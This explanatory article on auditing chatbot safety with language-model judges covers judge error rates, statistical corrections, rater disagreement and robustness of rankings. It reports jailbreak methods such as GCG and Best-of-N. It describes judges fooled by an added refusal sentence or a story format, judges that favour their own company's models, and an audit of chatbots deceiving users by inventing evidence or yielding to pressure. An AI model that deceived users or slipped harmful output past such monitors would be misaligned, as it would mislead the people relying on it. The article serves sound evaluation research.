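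At least two people should label each transcript, without knowing which chatbot produced it or what the judge decided. They need a written definition, preferably one that the auditor has tried out on other transcripts and then finalized. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Counts as Attack Success?* before one of them labelled 1,040 responses to attacks. They noticed that raters also need the right knowledge. A programmer can tell whether a piece of code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Schwinn and colleagues required the labellers they hired to pass a ten-example quiz first, and later agreed with 95% of the 90 assignments they reviewed.

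The auditor keeps each rater's original labels, even if the raters later settle their differences, because the disagreements show where the definition is unclear.

A judge's false positive rate should be calculated over the harmless responses, and its false negative rate over the harmful ones. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of how tense and language affect model safety, instead divides both kinds of error by all 270 responses that its two experts labelled. It reports a false positive rate of 3.7% (10 errors) and a false negative rate of 9.6% (26 errors). Its other published figures imply that about 195 responses were harmful and 75 harmless, which would make both rates about 13%. Anyone who used the published 3.7% to correct a harmful rate would subtract far too little.

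### Judging the output of attacks

Developers usually validate a safety classifier on a fixed set of responses and report high agreement with human labels. Schwinn and colleagues tested whether this agreement holds for responses produced by attacks. They sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models using five methods. These included sending the request unchanged, GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request, and Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of it.

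People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted those rated 3 or higher as harmful. The team rated 2,370 of the responses and hired labellers rated the other 4,272. This matches the conference abstract, but one passage of the paper gives the total as 6,442.

The researchers chose these responses from ones that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, to avoid spending their budget on obvious refusals. People found only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper gives 22% as the harmless share, but its counts are consistent only with 22% being harmful.) To compare the four classifiers, the researchers then took 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

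The classifiers' accuracy varied with the model under attack and the type of attack. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses to the GCG attack, the probability that another classifier, JailJudge, scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one was 0.64, where guessing would give 0.5. It fell to 0.48 for a version of GCG that uses a judge's feedback to improve the attack. Changing the cutoff for calling a response harmful could not make JailJudge reliable in either case.

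Some kinds of harm and some individual requests were harder to judge than others. On the 41 easiest requests, the classifiers' average accuracy rose from under 60% to 70%. Part of that gain comes from selection, because the researchers chose those 41 based on how accurately the classifiers had judged them.

The "coin flip" in the paper's title describes responses that one judge had already labeled as successful attacks, which are much harder to judge than a typical batch. In Wan and colleagues' study, eight judges all gave the same label to 928 of 1,040 responses, and nearly all of those were labeled as failed attacks. A judge can therefore be highly accurate over a whole audit but poor on the few responses that determine the attack success rate.

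Correcting for judge errors can change attack success rates substantially. In a comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack. It became the least successful when they multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that people also consider harmful. An attack that produces thousands of responses has more chances to produce a harmless one that the judge flags by mistake. The size of this effect is uncertain. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), people checked responses flagged by the same judge, StrongREJECT. They confirmed 59% of those from single attempts and 54% of those where only one of many attempts was flagged, compared with 22% in Schwinn and colleagues' sample.

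Schwinn and colleagues averaged their classifiers' scores and still found no clear correlation with the human ratings. Averaging reduces errors that differ from judge to judge, but these classifiers were often wrong about the same responses.

### Precision and recall

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares a trained classifier with prompted language models on 596 responses that HarmBench's developers collected to validate their classifier. Three people labelled each response, and Gao took the majority label as correct. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. The last column follows from Gao's figures, which imply that people considered about 45% of the responses harmful.

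| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

Qwen2.5-7B misses more than four in five harmful responses, but it is usually right when it flags a response, so it would look like the best judge if precision were the only measure.

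Gao recommends trained classifiers over prompted models, but the evidence is thin. The prompted judges were small open models, and Gao didn't tune their prompts. Gao also tested the HarmBench classifier on the kind of data its developers had used to check it. It classified 90% of these responses correctly, a far higher share than in Schwinn and colleagues' harder sample. Wan and colleagues got the opposite result with a larger model, GPT-4o, which was given explicit criteria. It missed 9 of the 48 responses that the human rater considered harmful, while the HarmBench classifier missed 21. Each wrongly flagged only a handful of harmless responses. An auditor therefore can't choose a judge by its type and has to test it on her own transcripts.

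### Apologies and stories

Judges can also react to features of a response that have nothing to do with harm. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 language models which of two responses was safer. In one test, the two responses were identical except that one began with an apology for being unable to help. The right answer is a tie, but most judges preferred the apologetic copy, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. Command R tended to prefer the copy without the apology, and Command R Plus was nearly unaffected.

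In a more realistic test, the judges compared responses from two different models. Adding an apology to all of one model's responses changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and swapping the order of the responses changed it by up to 29 points. A buyer who relies on these judges could therefore choose the wrong chatbot because it apologises more.

The judges that agreed most with people weren't always the least affected by apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if most safe responses in a labelled set begin with "I'm sorry", a judge can score well by looking for apologies. The auditor's sample should therefore include harmful transcripts that begin with a refusal or a disclaimer, even if she has to construct them.

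A panel of three judges did better than the individual judges in this study because the researchers chose judges with opposing biases, which voting can cancel out. This may be why voting helped here but averaging failed in Schwinn and colleagues' study. The panel was still sensitive to apologies and order.

Writing style has a similar effect. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 labelled responses as bullet points, news reports or stories. A person who labelled the new versions almost always gave them the original label. Rewriting the harmful responses as stories raised the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate from 12% to 36%, and that of another classifier, ShieldGemma, from 50% to 70%. Llama Guard missed no more harm but flagged slightly more harmless responses. Only 50 of the responses were harmful, so the rise from 12% to 36%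 comes from 12 responses, and the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

Gao found a similar fault in 2026. Adding one refusal sentence before a harmful response made the prompted judges change a correct "harmful" label in 39% to 88% of cases, while the HarmBench classifier almost never changed its label. It is unclear whether the newest models share these faults, because those prompted judges date from 2024, the models that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested are no newer, and Gao leaves leading commercial models to future work. An auditor can check a newer judge with little effort by adding a refusal sentence to transcripts that people have labelled harmful and counting how many of the judge's labels change.

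### Correcting the observed rate

Once the auditor knows the judge's error rates, she can correct for them. The true positive rate is 1 minus the false negative rate, so the earlier equation for the reported rate, with *t* as the true harmful rate, can be rearranged as

observed rate = false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × *t*,

and solving for *t* gives

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

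Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and have used it since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language-model judges. In the earlier example, the insurer's judge flagged 20% of transcripts, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 12.2%. The formula gives (0.20 − 0.122)/(0.90 − 0.122), or 10%, which is the true rate in that example.

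Correction can reverse a ranking when the judge makes different errors on different systems:

| | Observed harmful rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 30% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.70 = 14.3% |
| System B | 25% | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 / 0.55 = 36.4% |

After correction, B's harmful rate is more than twice A's, although the observed rates make B look slightly safer. The difference arises because the judge misses 40% of B's harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 20% of A's harmless ones. The judge could make these errors if B tends to put harmful advice in polite, heavily qualified language and A discusses dangerous subjects bluntly but harmlessly.

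Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision. This removes false positives but doesn't add back the harmful responses that the judge missed. It also requires precision measured on the audit's own flagged transcripts, because precision falls as harm becomes rarer. On Gao's data, where 45% of responses were harmful, the HarmBench classifier's precision was 0.835. If only 5% were harmful and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 20% of the responses and its precision would be about 0.24. Multiplying 20% by 0.835 would give 17%, more than three times the true rate.

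### Uncertainty in the corrected rate

The correction divides by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, a difference called Youden's J. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that flags harmful and harmless transcripts equally often has a J of 0. If the true positive rate is 35% and the false positive rate is 25%, J is 0.10, and each percentage point of error in the observed rate becomes ten points in the corrected rate. The formula assumes that the judge does better than chance, so it is useless if J is zero or negative.

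The error rates are themselves estimates. Suppose the judge labels *n* transcripts and flags a share *p* of them, and the error rates come from *h* transcripts that people considered harmful and *g* that they considered harmless. With independent samples, the variance of the corrected rate *t* is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *t*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*h* + (1 − *t*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*g*] / J²,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose the judge labels 1,000 transcripts from each of systems A and B, and people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones from each. The 95% interval then runs from about 4% to 25% for A and from 27% to 46% for B, so the reversal is fairly secure. With only 20 of each, the gap of 22 points has a margin of about 29 points either way, and the auditor couldn't say which system is safer.

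In this example, most of A's uncertainty comes from its false positive rate, because most of its transcripts are harmless. Labelling more harmless transcripts would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than labelling more harmful ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a method for dividing the labelling budget between the two.

The variance formula understates the uncertainty if the transcripts come in related groups, such as several conversations from the same brief. Repeatedly resampling whole groups can account for this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, resampled whole papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new error rates for the judge and reapplying the correction. The insurer's auditor could do the same with whole briefs. Resampling does not help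 if the judge's error rates were measured on a different kind of transcript.

### Error rates from another system

It would save a lot of work to measure a judge's error rates once and use them for every system. Wan and colleagues' data show what can go wrong. They ran the same GCG attack on two models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, and compared the HarmBench classifier with the human labels. The counts for each model follow from their published totals:

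| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 520 | 520 |
| Harmful according to the human rater | 22 (4.2%) | 26 (5.0%) |
| Flagged by the classifier | 23 (4.4%) | 10 (1.9%) |
| Harmful responses missed | 5 | 16 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 6 | 0 |

The classifier caught 77% of the harmful responses from Llama-2 but only 38% of those from Llama-3. Of the 16 it missed from Llama-3, 14 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. Correcting Llama-3's rate with the error rates from Llama-2 would give 0.9%, which is further from the human figure of 5.0% than the uncorrected 1.9%. Using Llama-3's error rates for Llama-2 would give 11.5% instead of 4.2%. The numbers of harmful responses are small and the labels come from one person, but chance would not easily explain the difference in true positive rates.

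A shared correction can also reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models judge whether two other models had answered exam questions correctly. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

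These labels were about correctness instead of harm, but the arithmetic is the same. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals, before using a shared correction. The shared correction can still be wrong when that difference is close to zero. On mathematics questions, it wrongly favoured Qwen even though the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's J didn't clearly differ between them.

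Schwinn and colleagues found that judges' accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model, so an auditor who has measured a judge on plain requests needs new human labels when she adds an attack. If she can't get them, she can report the raw rate and say that the judge's errors under that attack are unknown.

### Combining many judge labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make the estimate more precise. Fiedler describes a version in which

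estimated rate = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (judge's rate on all transcripts − judge's rate in the sample).

Suppose people label a random 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 transcripts and find 12 harmful. The judge flags 24% of those 100 but only 20% of all 1,000. The sample therefore probably contains, by chance, a larger share of harmful transcripts than the full set, and the human rate of 12% is probably a little high. With *λ* at 1, the estimate would fall by the full four-point difference between the judge's two rates, to 8%.

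The best value of *λ* depends on how closely the judge's labels track the human labels. For the insurer's judge and a true rate of 10%, the best *λ* is about 0.44, which gives an estimate of 10.2%. If the judge is no better than guessing, *λ* falls to about zero and the estimate is close to the rate from the human labels alone. The method is therefore safer than the correction formula, which becomes very unstable with a poor judge.

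The gain in precision can be modest. With this judge and an unlimited number of judged transcripts, 100 human labels would give about the same precision as 150 human labels alone. A better judge would save more labeling. The auditor also needs human labels for a random sample of each chatbot's transcripts, or for a sample she reweights to match the full set, so she can't save money by using one chatbot's labels for another.

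In Fiedler's biology comparison, the method correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, when the true lead was 4.8. The interval around the estimate, 5.9 to 23.7 points, excluded the true value. When the judge is this poor and labels are few, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for a better estimator.

### When people disagree about harm

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but people disagree about harm. In the 270-response study, two safety experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.69. One might object that a judge's "errors" are only differences of opinion, since a judge that disagrees with one group of people could agree with another.

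Some disagreements are mistakes. Gao had two people check 80 harmful responses to which the study had added harmless text, and they disagreed on five. A second look found all five harmful, and in two of them a refusal sentence had misled a rater just as it misled the judges. Discussion can resolve cases like these, but it is less likely to settle one from Wan and colleagues' study, in which a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Some judges flagged the violence, and others treated the story as a parody. Both readings are defensible unless the definition specifies whether obvious jokes count.

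Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that the usual yes-or-no question hides cases where a rater finds both answers reasonable. The rater has to pick one, and a language model judge may pick differently. The judge can then look inaccurate without having made a mistake, or look accurate because it happens to pick the same answers as the raters in these cases. The researchers propose letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option for cases where both are.

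The choice of question can change which judge an auditor selects. Guerdan and colleagues used five commercial language models to rate toxicity in online comments. The usual method, which treats a single forced answer as the truth, selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by their alternative. Prediction-powered inference has the same weakness because it makes the same assumption.

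An auditor can still report a range for the harmful rate. Suppose the raters consider 8 of the insurer's 100 transcripts clearly harmful and 80 clearly harmless, and accept either answer for the other 12. The harmful rate is then between 8% and 20%, depending on how the insurer treats the borderline transcripts. The chatbot passes a limit of 25% however they are treated, but whether it passes a limit of 10% depends on those 12 transcripts. A competitor with 22 clearly harmful transcripts out of 100 would have a higher measured rate however the insurer treated the borderline cases.

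If the insurer needs a single number, it must choose a cutoff, such as counting a transcript as harmful when at least half of the raters would accept that label. Guerdan and colleagues treat this cutoff as a policy decision. The auditor should publish the cutoff with the rate, and separately measure the judge's false positive and false negative rates on the clear cases, where only one label is acceptable.

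## Testing whether a ranking of systems holds

If the insurer is choosing between three chatbots, it may not matter much whether the best one misleads customers in 13% or 20% of conversations, as long as it is the best. But the order can change with the judge, as it did in Young's study, or when one judge makes different errors on different chatbots. The auditor therefore has to check whether the order stays the same under other reasonable measurement choices.

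### Listing the alternatives

Psychologists address this problem with multiverse analysis, in which they repeat an analysis under many reasonable combinations of choices and often plot the results as a specification curve. Fogliato and colleagues adapted the method to AI audits. They point out that a psychologist can hold the data fixed and vary only the analysis, whereas an AI audit generates its own conversations. Testing some alternative choices therefore requires new data.

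The insurer's auditor might list three judges from different companies, two probing models and two evidence bars. That makes 12 combinations, or 36 rates for the three chatbots. Only the second probing model requires new conversations, so running 100 briefs on each chatbot with both probing models takes 600 conversations. Each conversation is labelled six times, once for each pairing of judge and evidence bar. She also decides in advance how to count conversations in which a chatbot gives no answer.

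She writes this list before she sees any results. If she waited, she might find that one judge reverses the ranking and then think of a reason to exclude that judge.

Someone still has to decide which alternatives to include. Fogliato and colleagues consider an alternative defensible if it makes sense for what is being measured and is technically coherent. They also advise keeping the definition of what is being measured fixed. Replacing "false assurance" with "any false statement" would therefore create a different audit, and a different ranking from that audit wouldn't count against the original. They accept that deciding what is "reasonable" requires judgment and that the analysis is only as informative as the alternatives it includes.

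Suppliers can bias the list of alternatives in either direction. The supplier of the leading chatbot could propose five rewordings of one judge's prompt, which would probably agree with each other, making the order look stable. A rival could propose a judge so weak that its labels are nearly random, which would make any order look fragile. It seems sensible to let suppliers propose alternatives but leave the decision to the insurer, which bears the cost of a bad choice. The auditor can use human labels to admit only judges that reach a minimum accuracy on each chatbot's transcripts. How clear a violation must be is a policy question that human labels can't settle, so both evidence thresholds stay on the list.

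The share of combinations that favour one chatbot isn't the probability that it's the best, because the combinations aren't a random sample. If nine of the 12 put it first, for example, that doesn't give it a 75% chance of being the best. For the same reason, Fogliato and colleagues report ranges instead of variance components, which would estimate how much of the variation comes from each choice.

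### Drawing the curve

The auditor sorts the results from lowest to highest and plots each as a point with its confidence interval. A shaded band shows how much results vary when the same audit is rerun. A strip under the plot marks which judge, probing model and evidence threshold produced each point. If one judge's marks cluster at one end, the choice of judge probably explains much of the spread.

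To test a ranking, an auditor should plot the difference between two chatbots' rates, with both measured under the same combination of conditions, instead of plotting one chatbot's rate as she would for a claim about that chatbot alone. Rates can change a lot without changing the order much, as they did in Zhang's study of judge prompts.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that a gap between systems should probably not be decisive if it is smaller than the shift that reasonable alternatives cause. If "shift" means the change in each system's rate, this rule is too strict when an alternative raises or lowers all the rates together. It is better to compare the gap with how much the gap itself changes. If the gap keeps the same sign under every combination of alternatives and is usually larger than its margin of error, the order holds. If the sign changes only where the gap is within its margin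 of error, the audit needs more conversations. If the gap is clearly positive under one judge and clearly negative under another, the order depends on the judge, and more conversations won't help.

### The ASSERT deception audit

In the ASSERT audit, Fogliato and colleagues combined each of six kinds of deceptive behaviour, such as inventing evidence, with each of four situations: the user relies on the answer for a decision, states something false, challenges a contradiction, or asks for an official account. Each combination had five briefs, giving 120 conversations. xAI's Grok 4.3 played the user for up to six turns, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was both the target system and the judge. The judge labelled 82% of the conversations compliant.

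The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Compliance rate of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| None, fresh judge calls on the same transcripts | 81–83% |
| None, new conversations from the same briefs | 82–87% |
| Judge asked to flag any plausible evidence | about 80% |
| Judge asked to flag only unambiguous evidence | above 90% |
| GPT-5.5 plays the user | above 90% |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 as judge | 80% |
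| Grok 4.3 as judge | 95% |

Raising the evidence bar changed the rate more than lowering it did. Lowering it changed the rate by about two points, which is within rerun noise, so the original judge was probably already flagging almost anything plausible.

The rate also varied by situation, from 77% when the user stated something false to 87% when the user asked for an official account. Each situation had about 30 conversations, so the difference is about three conversations. Compliance could also really differ between situations, so these rates don't measure the same quantity. The published curve includes points for single situations, so not all of its spread is uncertainty about the overall rate.

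The GPT-5.5 and Opus judges left nearly the same share of the 120 transcripts unflagged, 82% and 80%, but disagreed on 26 of them. GPT-5.5 flagged 22 and Opus flagged 24, with only 10 in common (kappa 0.30). Opus more often flagged mild concessions to a persistent user, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual errors.

To test whether the ten-part rubric caused the disagreement, the researchers gave the judges the definition of deception and asked for a single overall verdict. Both judges then reported 84%, but they still disagreed on 20 transcripts, including 15 they had disagreed on before. Grok 4.3 reported 99%.

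### Three systems under three judges

Fogliato and colleagues also ran the briefs on Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 and had all three judges score all three systems. The table gives the compliance rates and, in brackets, the number of flagged transcripts out of 120, calculated from the published rates and totals.

| Target system | GPT-5.5 judge | Opus 4.7 judge | Grok 4.3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% (22) | 80% (24) | 95% (6) |
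| Opus 4.7 | 64% (43) | 97% (4) | 99% (1) |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% (60) | 67% (40) | 97% (4) |

Three systems make three pairs. The GPT-5.5 and Opus judges rank two pairs in the same order and one in the opposite order, so Kendall's correlation between their rankings is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The correlation is also 0.33 between the Opus and Grok judges. The GPT-5.5 and Grok judges agree on only one pair, which gives −0.33.

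These correlations are a poor guide here. With three systems and no ties, Kendall's correlation can take only four values, and it counts a reversal based on two transcripts the same as one based on twenty. The gaps between the systems are more informative. Here they are in percentage points, with approximate 95% margins that treat the conversations as independent:

| Pair | GPT-5.5 judge | Opus 4.7 judge | Grok 4.3 judge |
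|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 minus Opus 4.7 | +17.5 ± 11.0 | −16.7 ± 7.8 | −4.2 ± 4.2 |
| GPT-5.5 minus Grok 4.3 | +31.7 ± 11.3 | +13.3 ± 11.1 | −1.7 ± 5.1 |
| Opus 4.7 minus Grok 4.3 | +14.2 ± 12.4 | +30.0 ± 9.0 | +2.5 ± 3.6 |

The only ordering that holds under all three judges is that Opus 4.7 complies more often than Grok 4.3. GPT-5.5 is also clearly ahead of Grok 4.3 under two judges. The Grok judge reverses that order, but it flagged only ten transcripts across the pair, six from GPT-5.5 and four from Grok 4.3. If each flag were equally likely to fall on either system, a split at least that uneven would occur about 75% of the time.

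The Grok judge flagged only 11 of the 360 transcripts, so none of the gaps it found between systems are large enough to interpret. Human labels would show whether it was applying a strict but defensible standard of evidence or missing deception.

The order of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 depends on the judge. GPT-5.5 leads by 17.5 points under one judge and trails by 16.7 under another, and both gaps are well outside their margins of error. The audit therefore supports ranking Grok 4.3 below the other two, but not ranking those two against each other.

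Even the division into tiers is a little uncertain. Two of the gaps between tiers, 14.2 and 13.3 points, exceed their margins of error by only about two points. The true margins may be wider because conversations built from similar briefs aren't fully independent, but comparing the systems brief by brief might narrow them, since all the systems faced the same briefs.

With 120 conversations per system, a gap between two systems has to be about 13 points to be distinguishable from chance when rates are near 50%, and about 10 points when they are near 80%. An auditor would need about 1,000 conversations per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap when rates are near 80%.

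The choice of judge can affect which weak points an audit finds in each system even more than it affects the ranking. All three systems did worst on false statements when GPT-5.5 was the judge, and on giving in to pressure over several turns when Grok was. A developer who used either result to decide what to fix would mainly be responding to the choice of judge.

### Judges that favour their own company's models

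The GPT-5.5 and Opus judges each ranked their own model first. This could be self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate output from itself or related models more favourably than other judges do.

A test for whether a judge favours its own model has to account for how strictly that judge scores other systems. The GPT-5.5 judge gave GPT-5.5 82%, about six points less than the average of the other two judges, but it scored the other two systems about 33 points lower than the other judges did. Relative to how it scored those two systems, it favoured GPT-5.5 by about 27 points. The same calculation gives about 22 points each for the Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 judges.

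All three figures suggest self-preference, but three judges are too few to establish it. Of the six ways to pair the three judges with the three systems, pairing each judge with its own model gives the highest total score, which would happen by chance one time in six. The Grok judge's rates are also so close to 100% that percentage-point differences are hard to interpret.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) applied this test with four judges. The study deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and checked whether each of four models acknowledged the gap or answered as if nothing were missing. The same four models, each from a different company, then judged all 200 responses.

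A regression that allowed for differences between the models and between the judges' severity estimated the same-company effect at +0.35 log-odds (95% interval 0.16 to 0.56), which multiplies the odds of a favourable label by about 1.4. A response with a 75% chance of a favourable label from other judges would have about an 81% chance (roughly 78% to 84%) from a judge made by the same company as the model.

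There are 24 ways to pair four judges with four models, and the real pairing gave the strongest effect. That gives a p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04, the lowest this test could produce with a sample this small. The interval for GPT-5.5 alone included zero. Because the study had only one model per company, Afrasyab also can't tell whether judges favour their own company's models or the writing style closest to their own.

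Removing same-company judges changed the ranking. With GPT-5.5 as the only judge, the rates of overconfident answers were 6% for Opus 4.8, 14% for GPT-5.5, 16% for Grok 4.3 and 28% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When Afrasyab scored each model using only the other three companies' judges, the rates were 8% for Opus 4.8, 30% for GPT-5.5, 21% for Grok 4.3 and 33% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved GPT-5.5 from second to third. Afrasyab writes in the abstract that the best model changes, but Opus 4.8 comes first throughout the tables.

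GPT-5.5's second place was not secure, though. Its rate was 14% of 50 conversations and Grok 4.3's was 16%, a difference of one conversation. The two models tied at 21% on the test cases that Afrasyab considered properly constructed. With the full panel, the order did stay the same whichever single judge was removed. Opus 4.8's first place was much more secure, since it came first in all 5,000 resamples of the conversations.

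Poor test cases caused some of the disagreement between judges. Many of the cut messages ended mid-word, and some requests could still be answered or weren't clinical at all. The judges all agreed on 88% of responses to requests that really lacked necessary information, but on only 56% of responses to administrative and rewriting requests. An auditor whose judges disagree should check the test cases before adding more judges.

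Afrasyab acknowledges that leaving out each system's own judge is flawed because the systems are then scored by different sets of judges, some of which are harsher than others. In the ASSERT audit, this method would score GPT-5.5 at 87.5% and Opus 4.7 at 81.7%, but only the Opus score would include GPT-5.5's own judge, which is the harshest.

The auditor can avoid self-preference by comparing each pair of systems only under judges from companies that made neither system. In the ASSERT audit, the GPT-5.5 judge puts Opus 4.7 about 14 points ahead of Grok 4.3, and the Opus judge puts GPT-5.5 about 13 points ahead of Grok 4.3. The only neutral judge for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is Grok, which flagged too few transcripts to separate them. These comparisons give the same two tiers as before, so self-preference doesn't explain Grok 4.3's low position. Ordering the top two would require human judges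 or a judge from a fourth company.

### Comparisons that held under other judges

Some comparisons hold when several parts of the test are changed. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, scored 49 models on the quality of their emotional support, mainly using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The study isn't a safety audit, but it also judges behaviour that has no answer key. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-4.1, on a ten-point scale for knowing when not to give advice. The gap was 2.53 points with an expanded rubric, and between 1.38 and 2.22 points when models from three different families played the user. The main judge came from Anthropic and both GPT models came from OpenAI, so a judge's preference for its own company's models can't explain the result.

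The study's evidence on whole rankings is weaker. Huang and colleagues report correlations of 0.47 to 0.63 for five individual judge families and about 0.84 for the five combined. The higher combined figure is about what the standard formula for averaging gives when five judges correlate at around 0.5 with one another, and it doesn't rule out a bias that the judges share.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, compared commercial models with small open ones on two sets of harmful requests, AILuminate (1,200 prompts) and SORRY-Bench (440). They used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge on both sets and added a second evaluator for each: the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 for AILuminate, and SORRY-Bench's own judge. These are some of the unsafe rates:

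| Model | AILuminate, Haiku | AILuminate, Llama Guard | SORRY-Bench, Haiku | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2% | 1.5% | 5.5% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.3% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.8% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 13.1% |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 54.5% | 26.9% | 53.6% | 83.0% |

The order of the three commercial models depends on the column. Sonnet 5 has the highest unsafe rate in the first column, the lowest in the second, and the middle rate in the other two. Most of these gaps are too small to interpret. On SORRY-Bench, for example, Haiku flagged 15 responses from GPT-5.5, 21 from Sonnet 5 and 24 from Opus 4.8.

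The commercial models look like a separate tier on AILuminate, but not on SORRY-Bench. On SORRY-Bench, Haiku flagged 24 of Opus 4.8's 440 responses and 25 of the 436 from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a tiny open model. Under SORRY-Bench's own judge, Qwen has a lower rate than all three commercial models. VibeThinker-1.5B, a small reasoning model, does much worse than the others in every column.

How missing responses are counted also affects the ranking. About a fifth of GPT-5.5's responses were empty or blocked by the provider, and Latif and colleagues counted them as safe. Among the responses the judge read, its unsafe rates were 3.0% and 4.3%, which removes much of its lead over Opus 4.8 on AILuminate. VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 64% of the AILuminate prompts. Its unsafe rate is 18.3% over those answers but 11.7% over all prompts. Qwen2.5-3B's rate of 15.5% lies between the two, so the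 choice of denominator determines which of the two models looks safer.

Latif and colleagues ran four sizes of another open model, Qwen3, with step-by-step reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the unsafe rate for all four sizes under all three judges (Haiku, Llama Guard and SORRY-Bench's own). The rates themselves varied widely between judges. Without reasoning, the largest version's unsafe rate was 18.3% under Haiku, 3.6% under Llama Guard and 37.1% under SORRY-Bench's judge. The ranking of the two largest versions also depended on the judge, with the larger one safer only under Llama Guard.

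Each comparison used the same model with one setting changed, so the judge was reading similar writing, which may have helped. But judges don't always make similar errors on related models. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, compared two common safety judges on more than five million responses from 25 models. The judges' attack success rates differed by up to 24 points depending on the model, and the gap varied even among four models derived from Mistral 7B.

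### Reporting a ranking, tiers or pairs

These studies suggest that a ranking is most likely to hold when the gaps between systems are large and the rates aren't all close to 0% or 100%. The best and worst systems usually keep their places more reliably than those in the middle. Rankings are also more likely to hold when the rubric leaves little to interpret. When Fogliato and colleagues audited whether a system infers sensitive attributes, such as a person's religion, no change they compared moved the overall rate by more than about six points. They tested only one system this way, so they didn't test whether a ranking holds, but stable rates make that more likely.

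A statistically significant gap under one judge isn't enough to establish that one system is safer than another. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two 2024 models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 313 harmful requests. An automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a difference that would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time if the models were equally safe. Human labelers rated 92% and 90% as safe, a difference that could easily be chance. The automated judge had underestimated the safety of both models, but Claude's by more than twice as much.

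A full ranking gives an order for every pair of systems, so the auditor should publish one only if each neighbouring pair passes the test. Otherwise she can group the systems into tiers, provided every system in a higher tier beats every system in a lower one under all the judges that can distinguish the two. If the systems can't be divided this way, she can still report the individual pairs whose order holds. That may be all the insurer needs if it is only deciding whether to replace its current chatbot with one particular rival.

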